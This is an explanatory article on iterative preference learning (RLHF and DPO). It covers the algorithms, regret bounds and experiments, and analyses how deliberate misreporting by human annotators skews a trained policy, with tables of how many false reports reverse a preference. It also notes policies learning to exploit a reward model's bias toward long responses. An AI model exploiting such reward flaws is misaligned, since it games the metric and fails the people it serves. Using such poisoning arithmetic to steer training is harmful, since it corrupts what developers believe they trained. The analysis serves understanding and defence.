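# Iterative Preference Learning from Human Annotators, and Its Assumption That They Answer Truthfully

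## What is iterative preference learning, and how does one round work?

In iterative preference learning, a developer trains a language model in repeated rounds on people's judgments of its responses. In each round, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person says which one is better. Once there are enough of these comparisons, the developer uses them to update the model. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round.

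Iterative preference learning is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. The developer first trains a model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human comparisons and fits a scoring model to them, and finally optimises the language model against those scores. The iterative version repeats the second and third steps with the improved model.

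Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training. One of these, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no human judge because a program can check the answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Lambert puts human comparisons in a separate stage, which deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Honest answers from people matter a lot in this stage because there is no answer key to check them against.

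Annotators (also called labelers or workers) are the people who compare responses for training. An annotator's preference is what they actually favour, and their report is what they tell the system. The policy, π, is the language model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is an earlier version of the model, usually the one produced by the first step. Training keeps the policy close to π_ref.

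### The steps of a round

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, describe a loop that comes down to four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample two responses from the current policy, or one response from each of two variants of it.
3. Show each pair to an annotator and record which response the annotator reports as better.
4. Add the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, update the policy on the whole collection, and start again.

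Step 2 uses variants because two samples from exactly the same model can be so alike that a choice between them carries little information. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic's Claude project paired models from different points in training. Meta's Llama 2 project also varied the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

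Step 3 asks for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because people find comparisons easier to give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the idea to language models, found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. The paper's annotators picked the best of four responses, which spreads the effort of reading a prompt over more options.

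### From reports to rewards

Step 4 requires a theory of what a comparison means. The usual starting point is a preference oracle, a theoretical stand-in for the annotators. It assigns each prompt and pair of responses a fixed probability that the first response beats the second, and each report is like the toss of a coin weighted by that probability.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, adds an account of where the probability comes from. Every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two rewards:

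P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 0.5. If one reward is higher by 1, that response is preferred with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can show the difference between two rewards but not their absolute values.

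Nobody observes r directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model. They take a language model, attach a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole thing until the reports they have collected become as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose y_w over y_l, the loss to minimise is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the other, and it grows when the scores are in the wrong order.

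Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model forces preferences to be transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. People do not always choose that way, and a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's preferences are transitive. The paper also cites an accuracy of about 70 per cent for reward models in practice. That is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because annotators themselves split. Where the true lead is 1, even a perfect reward model would predict only 73 per cent of their reports. Ye and colleagues drop the reward and use only the preference oracle. But their oracle still draws each report from a fixed probability, so the more general theory also relies on truthful reporting.

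### The objective and its solution

A policy that maximises the reward model's score and nothing else tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those that annotators have compared, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards odd responses that score well and read badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

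average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's responses, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The positive number β, written η in some papers, sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

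The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The proof solves the formula for r and substitutes the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt.

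The formula is exact, but nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. One way round this is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards those with higher scores. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

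To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability of a report in terms of the policy and the reference policy, both of which a computer can evaluate. The DPO loss for one comparison is therefore

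−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The worse the policy's implied rewards fit the annotator's report, the more the step changes the policy. This is true whether the report corrects an error or misstates what the annotator prefers.

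### An example with two responses

Suppose a user asks what a clause in a contract means, and the policy can give only response A, which is short and clear, or response B, which is long and evasive. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.70. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, so an annotator reports preferring A with probability 0.73. With β = 0.5, the solution is as follows.

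| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| exp(reward / β) | 7.39 | 1.00 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward / β) | 2.22 | 0.70 |
| New probability (after dividing by Z = 2.92) | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The policy's probability of giving A rises from 30 to 76 per cent. With a stricter penalty (β = 1) it would rise only to 54 per cent, and with a looser one (β = 0.1) it would rise above 99.9 per cent.

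DPO reaches the same policy without computing any rewards. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69 per comparison. When the policy's probabilities reach 0.76 and 0.24, the first term in the loss is 0.5 × log(0.76 / 0.30) = 0.46 and the second is 0.5 × log(0.24 / 0.70) = −0.54. They differ by 1, which is the true reward gap. The average loss is then at its minimum of 0.58, which is above zero because annotators report preferring B in 27 of every 100 comparisons.

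Before a second round, the developer must choose whether to update the reference policy. If the developer keeps the original one, more reports on A and B only make the estimate of the reward gap more precise, and A stays near 76 per cent. If the developer resets the reference policy to the latest policy, the same kind of reports shift the policy further towards A, which rises to 96 per cent after the second round and past 99 per cent after the third. Xiong and colleagues keep the original throughout. They observe that with resets, each step is small, but the steps add up until the reward dominates the final policy, much as if there had been no penalty. Practice varies. In the experiments of *Humanline* (2025), for instance, each round loads both the policy and the reference policy from the last saved version.

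### Offline, iterative and online learning

The DPO loss works on comparisons from any source, so developers can choose when to collect them. In offline learning, they use a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, often of responses from other models. In iterative learning, they have annotators compare a large batch of the current policy's responses between updates. Fully online learning would update the policy after each comparison.

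*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) places offline, iterative and online learning on one scale, based on how often the model that writes the responses is updated to match the model in training. This never happens in offline learning, happens infrequently in iterative learning, and happens at every training step in online learning.

Writers use the word "online" in two ways, which causes some confusion. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "online DPO" means that the current policy writes several new responses at every step and a reward model picks the best and the worst, with no human input during the run. A survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, also allows the rewards in online training to come from a reward model. Xiong and colleagues instead call learning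 online if the developer can still put questions to people during training. They would classify the *Guide*'s "online DPO" as offline, because they count a method as offline if it trains a reward model once and then uses it to label everything, even when the responses are new.

The second definition is more useful when the honesty of annotators is in question. Annotators who answer once, before training, can misreport, but only those who return in every round can adjust their reports to how the model has changed.

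Developers usually collect answers in batches because fully online collection is hard to run, as Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019. Their system was close to fully online. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with annotators at any time and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Because data collection, reward modelling and policy training all ran together, a bug in any of them broke the whole process, and engineers could not easily work on one part alone.

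Quality control was the other difficulty. By the time a check identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's reports. Such checks are slow because careful people disagree too. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with the contractor's annotators on only 38 per cent of the sentiment questions, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. With this much ordinary disagreement, it takes many reports to identify a careless annotator, and even more to identify a dishonest one.

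Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batches were the right middle ground. The developer collects a batch, trains the reward model on it, freezes the reward model while the policy trains, then collects the next batch. The wait between batches leaves time to inspect the reports before training on them. Meta used this method for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

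### Human annotators and their stand-ins

Many published experiments on iterative preference learning have no human annotator in the loop. Dong and colleagues use a substitute because, they note, open-source groups usually cannot afford human comparisons. They tried two kinds, both trained on public collections of comparisons. One is an ordinary reward model, which scores each response separately. The other is a language model that takes both responses and outputs the letter of the better one, and the probabilities it gives to the two letters serve as the preference. In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues define an existing reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the ground truth.

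A simulated annotator can be perfectly consistent and still choose text that people don't prefer. Ziegler and colleagues first used a classifier trained on product reviews as a mock annotator that always chose the more positive text. With 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices, training worked nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier's scores. They then asked people to pick the more positive and happy continuation of a story. The annotators preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to text from the classifier-trained model 77 per cent of the time.

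Such experiments can settle very little about whether human annotators answer honestly. A reward model makes mistakes, some of them systematic, but it isn't paid and has no stake in how the policy turns out. Success with a simulated annotator shows that an algorithm works when the answers come from a fixed preference, which the theory already assumes. Simulation doesn't remove people from the process either, since Dong and colleagues' models learned from datasets that include human reports, along with any deliberate distortion in them.

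The theory allows for honest error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the worse response, more often when the two are close, and these errors average out over many reports. Ye and colleagues also mention annotators who err through limited time, attention or care, and give this as one reason for staying close to the reference policy. Deliberate misreports need not depend on the size of the reward gap, and they can all skew the results in the same direction. In the example with responses A and B, 100 honest reports would split about 73 to 27. If ten annotators who favour A report B instead, the split becomes 63 to 37. The loss treats those ten reports like the other ninety, so the estimated reward gap falls from about 1 to 0.53, and the policy gives A with probability 0.55 rather than 0.76.

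The standard methods assume that every annotator answers truthfully and that all the answers come from one fixed preference. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, assume a dataset of comparisons sampled from the true preference distribution.

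## How do the standard algorithms work, and where do they assume honest answers?

Replacing real annotators with a preference oracle lets researchers prove how many comparisons a developer needs to get a near-optimal policy. Xiong and colleagues proved such a guarantee for the Bradley-Terry model, and Ye and colleagues proved one for preferences that no reward function can describe. Dong and colleagues turned the algorithms into a practical recipe.

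### One policy exploits and the other explores

Xiong and colleagues treat the task as a contextual bandit, a standard problem in which a learner sees a situation, picks an action and gets feedback only on that action. Here the situation is a prompt, the actions are two responses, and the feedback is a report of which is better. The aim is still to maximize average reward after the KL penalty.

The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists d known features and θ holds their d unknown weights. In each round, the developer fits θ to all the reports so far by maximum likelihood, the same method that trains a reward model.

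The estimate is reliable only for differences that annotators have already judged. Suppose that nearly all past pairs differed in length and hardly any in politeness. The reports then pin down the weight on length but leave the weight on politeness almost open. The paper measures this uncertainty for a new pair as

u = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ), where Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)

The matrix Σ is the sum of ΔΔᵀ over all past comparisons, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. For example, with one feature, λ = 1, and a difference of 1 in every pair, the uncertainty falls from 1 before any comparisons to 0.1 after 99.

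Each round uses two policies, the main agent and the enhancer, which each write one response in every pair. The main agent maximises the penalised reward under the current estimate, so it exploits what the reports have already shown. The developer chooses the enhancer to make the comparison informative, picking the policy with the greatest uncertainty relative to the main agent. The developer considers only policies for which β × KL(enhancer ‖ main agent) is no larger than that uncertainty, so the enhancer doesn't diverge from the main agent further than the information justifies.

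The main theorem assumes the linear reward, reports drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and an exact solution to the optimisation in each round. If each round collects about d/(γ²ε²) comparisons, then after roughly d log d rounds, at least one main agent is within about ε of the best policy with high probability. The total number of comparisons grows as d²/(γ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many comparisons, and so does doubling the number of features. γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) depends on B, the maximum size of the weights. If B rises from 1 to 3, the factor 1/γ² rises from 26 to 490. When one response is far better than the other, almost every report favours it, so the reports show little about the exact size of the gap.

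The number of rounds stays small because each informative comparison reduces uncertainty in one direction, and there are only d directions. But the theorem doesn't identify which round is the good one, so the developer has to test every round's policy on a validation set.

A simpler version of the algorithm uses the reference policy as the enhancer and does no deliberate exploration. It needs an initial dataset that already covers the differences between the best policy and the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues think this requirement can be realistic, citing Llama 2, which combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with about 1.4 million new ones.

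If the developer can't collect new reports, the recommended method is pessimism, which subtracts the uncertainty from the estimated reward. This keeps the policy away from responses that look good only because annotators have never judged anything like them. It doesn't protect the policy from a false report, because a false report lowers the measured uncertainty exactly as much as a true one.

### A game with no reward function

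Ye and colleagues use only the preference oracle, which gives the probability P*(x, y₁, y₂) that y₁ beats y₂. They require only that the two responses' probabilities of winning add up to one.

Without rewards there may be no best response. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. A policy that always gives A then loses two times out of three to one that always gives C, and the same problem affects B and C. So the paper defines the goal as a game between two policies, with the score

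J(π₁, π₂) = average P*(x, y₁, y₂) − β × KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

The first player chooses a policy to raise the score, and the second chooses one to lower it. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and in it both players use the same policy. In the example, if the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, so does the equilibrium policy. Any other policy then wins exactly half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

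The algorithm again has a main agent and an enhancer. In each round, the developer estimates P* by maximum likelihood from all past reports and uses the equilibrium policy for that estimate as the main agent. The enhancer is the policy with the greatest uncertainty relative to the main agent. The two policies then produce m pairs, and the oracle supplies m reports.

The theorem for this algorithm assumes a finite set of candidate preference functions that includes the true P*. It also assumes that the developer can compute the equilibrium exactly. The number of rounds T must be at least twice the eluder coefficient, which measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising in light of the old ones. The batch size is

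m = 18 × T × log(2T × N / δ) / ε²

where N is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the T main agents is then within ε of the equilibrium value, even against its strongest rival. If the penalty is weak, that policy wins at least a share 0.5 − ε of its comparisons against any rival.

The proof averages the squared uncertainty over the rounds. Because T is at least twice the eluder coefficient, this average is at most 1/2, so at least one round has a squared uncertainty of at most 1/2. In that round, a small error on the past comparisons implies a small error on the new ones.

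With T = 10, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 357,000 comparisons per round and 3.6 million in total. This is a worst case, but it is within an order of magnitude of the million or more comparisons that Meta collected. The total grows with the logarithm of N, so a trillion candidates would raise it by only 70 per cent.

Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a fixed dataset, but they doubt that it helps with language models. The guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the responses of the equilibrium policy and its rivals. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model, which means that typical responses from one are almost impossible under the other. A dataset written by one model may therefore contain very little information about another. This is their main argument for asking annotators again in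 every round.

### The practical recipe

Neither algorithm runs as written, because nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network. Dong and colleagues keep the principle of comparing responses that differ a lot without straying far from the current policy. Starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, they proceed as follows:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on public collections of comparisons.
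2. Divide 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000.
3. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
4. Rank the responses with the reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
5. Run DPO on all the pairs so far with β = 0.1, and begin the next round.

They keep the original model as the reference policy throughout, but start each round's training from the previous round's weights. This halved the training time compared with restarting from the original model, and they saw no loss of quality. In 2024, the resulting model scored 31.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, while ordinary offline DPO scored 22.5 per cent. This was strong for a small open model at the time. The work's lasting contribution is the procedure, which the team published with code and data.

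In a departure from the theory that matters for honesty, the recipe ranks responses with a reward model, which always puts the same pair in the same order. The theory's oracle sometimes prefers the worse response, and how often it does so shows the size of the gap between the two. If one response wins every comparison, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. In principle, DPO would then keep widening the gap for as long as training lasted, so both β and the length of training limit the policy. Dong and colleagues make two passes over the data in each round.

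### Sharper bounds from 2025 and 2026

Later papers examine whether a developer needs deliberate exploration at all. They measure success by regret, the total loss over all rounds beyond that of a benchmark, here the best policy under the penalised objective. Most of them use only one comparison per round.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse an algorithm with no enhancer. It draws one response from the best policy under the current estimate and the other from the reference policy. They prove that regret over T rounds grows only as log T, for both the Bradley-Terry model and the general oracle, whereas the earlier result by Ye and colleagues implies growth of order √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. According to Wu, Yang and colleagues, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025)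 had already reached log T, but for a learner that explores deliberately and observes rewards directly.

The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its reference probability. Every response the reference policy can produce therefore keeps some chance of being sampled, and this random sampling provides the exploration.

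How much it explores depends on β. With β = 1, the largest factor is 2.7, but with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension (their version of the eluder coefficient) from the bound. For the Bradley-Terry model they get a regret of order

(1/β) × e^(2/β) × log T × log(N × T / δ)

where N is now the number of candidate reward functions. The factor e^(2/β) is 7.4 when β = 1 and about 485 million when β = 0.1, the value in the experiments of both Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues. At that setting, the bound says almost nothing about practice. The same paper gives a bound for deliberate exploration that has no exponential factor but does depend on the eluder dimension.

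A small simulation with three prompts, three responses and direct feedback on rewards fits this pattern. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than deliberate exploration under strong and moderate penalties, but deliberate exploration overtook it as the penalty weakened. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly supports deliberate exploration when β is small, for the game without rewards. It shows that naive exploration leaves an exponential dependence on 1/β, and it proposes an explicit method to remove it.

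Bounds for fixed datasets have improved too. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that the error in games with a KL penalty falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Earlier work had 1/√n. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times the data instead of a hundred. The proof doesn't use pessimism, but it still requires a dataset with good coverage.

All these bounds describe how fast an estimate approaches the oracle's probabilities. They don't make those probabilities any more likely to match what annotators prefer.

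### Fixed and reset reference policies

The guarantees above hold for a fixed reference policy. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that resetting it after each round turns iterative DPO into a proximal point method, an optimisation technique that takes a series of steps and penalises the distance of each from the last. After T rounds, the policy is proportional to

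π_ref(y | x) × exp( [r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) + … + r_T(x, y)] / β )

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards estimated in each round. If every round gives the same estimate, T rounds with resets produce the same policy as a single round with β/T in place of β.

The algorithm therefore approaches the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward. He and colleagues prove that the distance to that policy scales as β/T plus a statistical error, which falls with more comparisons per round and grows with more rounds. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, a set of policies large enough to contain every update, and a limit on how far apart two policies can be.

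The choice also determines how a misreport affects the trained policy. In the earlier contract question example with β = 0.5, about 73 of 100 truthful reports favour A, the better response. The table shows the probability that the trained policy gives A when some annotators who favour A report B in every round.

| Reports for A, out of 100 | Fixed reference policy | Reset, after 3 rounds | Reset, after 5 rounds |
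|---|---|---|---|
| 73 (all truthful) | 0.76 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 63 (10 misreports) | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 43 (30 misreports) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With a fixed reference policy, the result depends on the size of the reported gap, so even ten misreports do lasting damage. With resets, the final result depends on which response has the majority. Ten misreports only slow the policy's shift toward the better response, but thirty reverse the majority, and the policy almost stops giving that response. Resetting therefore protects against a small dishonest group but makes a large one more harmful.

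### Why more reports do not correct a misreport

The table treats the shares of reports as exact. In practice, a developer has a limited number of reports and estimates the reward gap from them. Suppose that k out of n reports favour A. For a gap g, the log-likelihood is

k × log σ(g) + (n − k) × log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to g is k − n × σ(g), which is zero when σ(g) = k/n. The maximum-likelihood estimate of g is therefore log(k / (n − k)). It depends only on the share of reports for A, not on why annotators gave them.

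The estimate has random error because the share of n reports that favor A rarely equals the underlying probability, p, exactly. Its standard error is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). The next table gives the typical estimate and a margin of two standard errors.

| Number of reports | All truthful (p = 0.73) | One in ten misreports (p = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 ± 0.45 | 0.53 ± 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 ± 0.045 | 0.53 ± 0.041 |
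| 1,000,000 | 0.99 ± 0.005 | 0.53 ± 0.004 |

The margins shrink by a factor of ten with every hundredfold increase in data, but the misreports keep the estimate at 0.53. With 100 reports, the two ranges overlap, and a cautious developer would accept that the gap could be almost 1. With 10,000 reports, the developer would confidently rule out the true gap.

Carelessness has a milder effect. If annotators press the wrong button in one out of ten comparisons, whichever response they prefer, the share for A falls to 68 per cent and the estimated gap to 0.78. More data doesn't correct this either. But such slips can't reverse the order of two responses unless they affect more than half of the reports. Deliberate misreports all favour the same response, so in this example 24 in every 100 are enough to reverse the order.

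The same reasoning applies to the theorems. Suppose annotators misreport consistently, so that they report preferring A to B with a fixed probability that differs from their true one. If the set of candidates includes these false probabilities, every step of Ye and colleagues' proof still works with them in place of P*. The result is a policy within ε of the best one for the reported preferences, but the theorem doesn't limit how bad that policy is for the true ones.

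Dong and colleagues encountered a systematic error of this kind that didn't involve dishonesty. Their reward model slightly favoured long responses, with an average correlation of 0.06 between reward and length, and the trained policy wrote much longer responses than the starting model. They suspected the reward model was the cause and subtracted a length penalty from its scores. They could do this because length is easy to measure, but a developer who doesn't know in which direction annotators are distorting their reports can't make a similar correction.

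### The four assumptions about the oracle

The guarantees make four assumptions about the oracle:

1. One set of probabilities describes all annotators.
2. Each report is an independent draw from those probabilities.
3. The probabilities do not depend on what the algorithm has done or will do.
4. The probabilities stay the same from round to round.

A developer who puts everyone's reports into one likelihood assumes a single oracle. This can give a misleading estimate even when annotators are truthful. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators prefer B by 1 and the other 30 prefer A by 3. On average, A is better by 0.2, but only 47 per cent of their truthful reports favour A, so the estimate puts B ahead by 0.10. This happens because a comparison records the direction of a preference and gives only weak evidence of its strength. The general oracle doesn't solve this, because it too holds only the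 group's average, and an annotator who answers twice as many questions has twice the weight in that average.

The proofs rely on independence to calculate a margin of error from the number of reports. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the prompt and the two responses, the feedback is independent of the past. Suppose that 100 annotators each judge the same pair 100 times and each repeats their first answer every time. The developer has 10,000 reports, but they contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, so the true margin is ten times as wide as the formula suggests. The formula also understates the margin when annotators agree on their answers in advance or when one person answers through several accounts.

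The third assumption is that annotators do not adapt to the algorithm, although the algorithm may adapt to them. Exploration depends on the algorithm adapting, since the enhancer seeks out pairs with few past reports. In the proofs, the chance of a report for y₁ is P*(x, y₁, y₂), regardless of the current estimate, the size of β or the developer's plans. A strategic annotator would take all of these into account. Exploration even makes misreporting more effective, because it directs questions to the pairs where each report counts most. One more report can change the share for y₁ by up to ten percentage points if nine people have already judged the pair, but by at most a tenth of a point if 999 have.

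Assuming that the oracle stays the same lets the developer train on old and new reports together. Suppose that 73 out of 100 reports favour A in one round and 43 out of 100 in the next, after some annotators have changed their strategy. The pooled share is 58 per cent, which gives an estimated gap of 0.32, wrong for both rounds. If the developer discarded old reports, the estimate would follow the change more closely, but most of the data that the guarantees depend on would be lost.

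The algorithms use the oracle once more at the end, to choose a policy. The theorems guarantee only that some round produces a good one, so the developer must compare the policies from different rounds on a validation set. If the annotators who misreported during training also supply the validation comparisons, the test will favour the policy that their misreports produced.

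## What does each new round of annotation add, and what can it make worse?

Experiments support the theoretical case for asking annotators again in every round. Training on the current policy's responses usually beats training on a fixed dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. In most of these experiments, the preference labels come from a reward model, so the results are better evidence for collecting new responses than for collecting new reports from human annotators. More rounds can also make a policy worse, even when every annotator answers truthfully.

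### Fresh responses against a fixed dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early test with human annotators. They trained some policies on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models, and others on a mixture that included responses from later, better models. Annotators preferred the policies trained on the mixture. Both datasets were the same size, so the difference came from which responses people had judged.

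In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers at Meta and New York University later varied the timing much more finely. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it with DPO. For chat, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The runs differed only in how often the researchers updated the model that wrote the responses.

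| Updates to the model that writes the responses | Chat: win rate (%) | Mathematics: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 steps | too unstable | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | not tested |
| Every step (online) | 83.1 | 58.7 |

The chat column gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The mathematics column gives accuracy on the 500 problems in Math500. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses, so even the fixed data came from a model closely related to the policy being trained. The gaps of 30 points in chat and 5 in mathematics therefore measure the benefit of generating new responses as the policy changes.

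Occasional updates worked about as well as constant ones, which helps anyone who collects human reports in batches. But the batches in the chat runs were small. Going through all 1,000 prompts took 32 steps, so updating every 10 steps means collecting a new batch after about 300 pairs. The full run of 1,500 steps used roughly 47,000 pairs, which a reward model can judge in hours. A team of annotators would have to work through them in about 150 separate batches.

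The chat gains also call for some caution because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses and the policies learned to write them, although the researchers adjusted for length when they chose which version to keep. A policy can also lose skills that the reward doesn't measure, even as it improves at what is rewarded. Training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

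Studies disagree about which tasks benefit. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) keeps the algorithm fixed and changes only the source of the data. It concludes that a policy's own responses help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. In the Meta experiments, by contrast, chat gained far more than mathematics.

The results may differ partly because the experiments used different fixed datasets. Responses from a stronger model are harder to beat than old responses from the model in training. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base, a model with no instruction training, on pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This worked clearly better than training on Mistral-Base's own pairs, probably because the larger model's responses were much better to begin with. If a weak model writes eight poor answers to a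 prompt, even an excellent annotator can only pick the least bad. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which could already follow instructions, did better when trained on their own responses.

Collecting frequent judgments during training is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which the developer generates one batch of the policy's own responses before training and mixes it with existing data. This provides some up-to-date comparisons with only one more round of annotation.

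### How much of the gain needs new reports?

A new round normally adds both new responses and new judgments. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested the effect of adding new responses with judgments that contain no new information from the annotators.

The researchers used Pythia-2.8B, another small open model, and 4,700 training prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. A "golden" reward model stood in for the annotators and chose between two existing responses to each prompt. Offline DPO trained directly on those choices. For iterative DPO, they first trained an explicit preference model, which is an ordinary reward model, on the same choices. Then, in each of three rounds, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the preference model picked the best and worst response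 to each.

Iterative DPO reached an average win rate of 72.7 per cent under the golden reward model, compared with 63.3 per cent for offline DPO. This is puzzling at first, because both methods started from the same choices, and processing a dataset cannot add information to it.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the explicit model extracts the information better. DPO's implied rewards come from the policy itself, which has far more freedom to fit chance patterns in the data. A language model's last layer has a separate set of weights for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, while a reward model's has a single set that produces one number. When the researchers flipped the choices at random, the policy memorised them, and the explicit model did no better than guessing. On real data, the explicit model predicted preference probabilities more accurately and was better at finding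 the best and worst of up to 16 responses.

This suggested a way to gain some of the benefit without new rounds. Ordinary DPO pushes the predicted probability that the chosen response wins towards 1. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) replaces the 1 with a softer target:

target = α + (1 − α) × p̂

Here p̂ is the explicit model's probability that the chosen response is better, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the original report. With α = 1, DP3O is the same as DPO.

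The contract question with responses A and B shows why this can help. Annotators truthfully prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If p̂ is accurate and α = 0.5, the target for A is 0.865 when an annotator reports preferring A and 0.365 when an annotator reports preferring B. The average target is still 0.73, but the two targets are half as far apart as the original values of 1 and 0, so the policy aims at the same result with less random variation. If p̂ is wrong, the average shifts, so the method reduces random error but adds any bias in the explicit model.

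Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment after randomly flipping 30 or 45 per cent of the choices.

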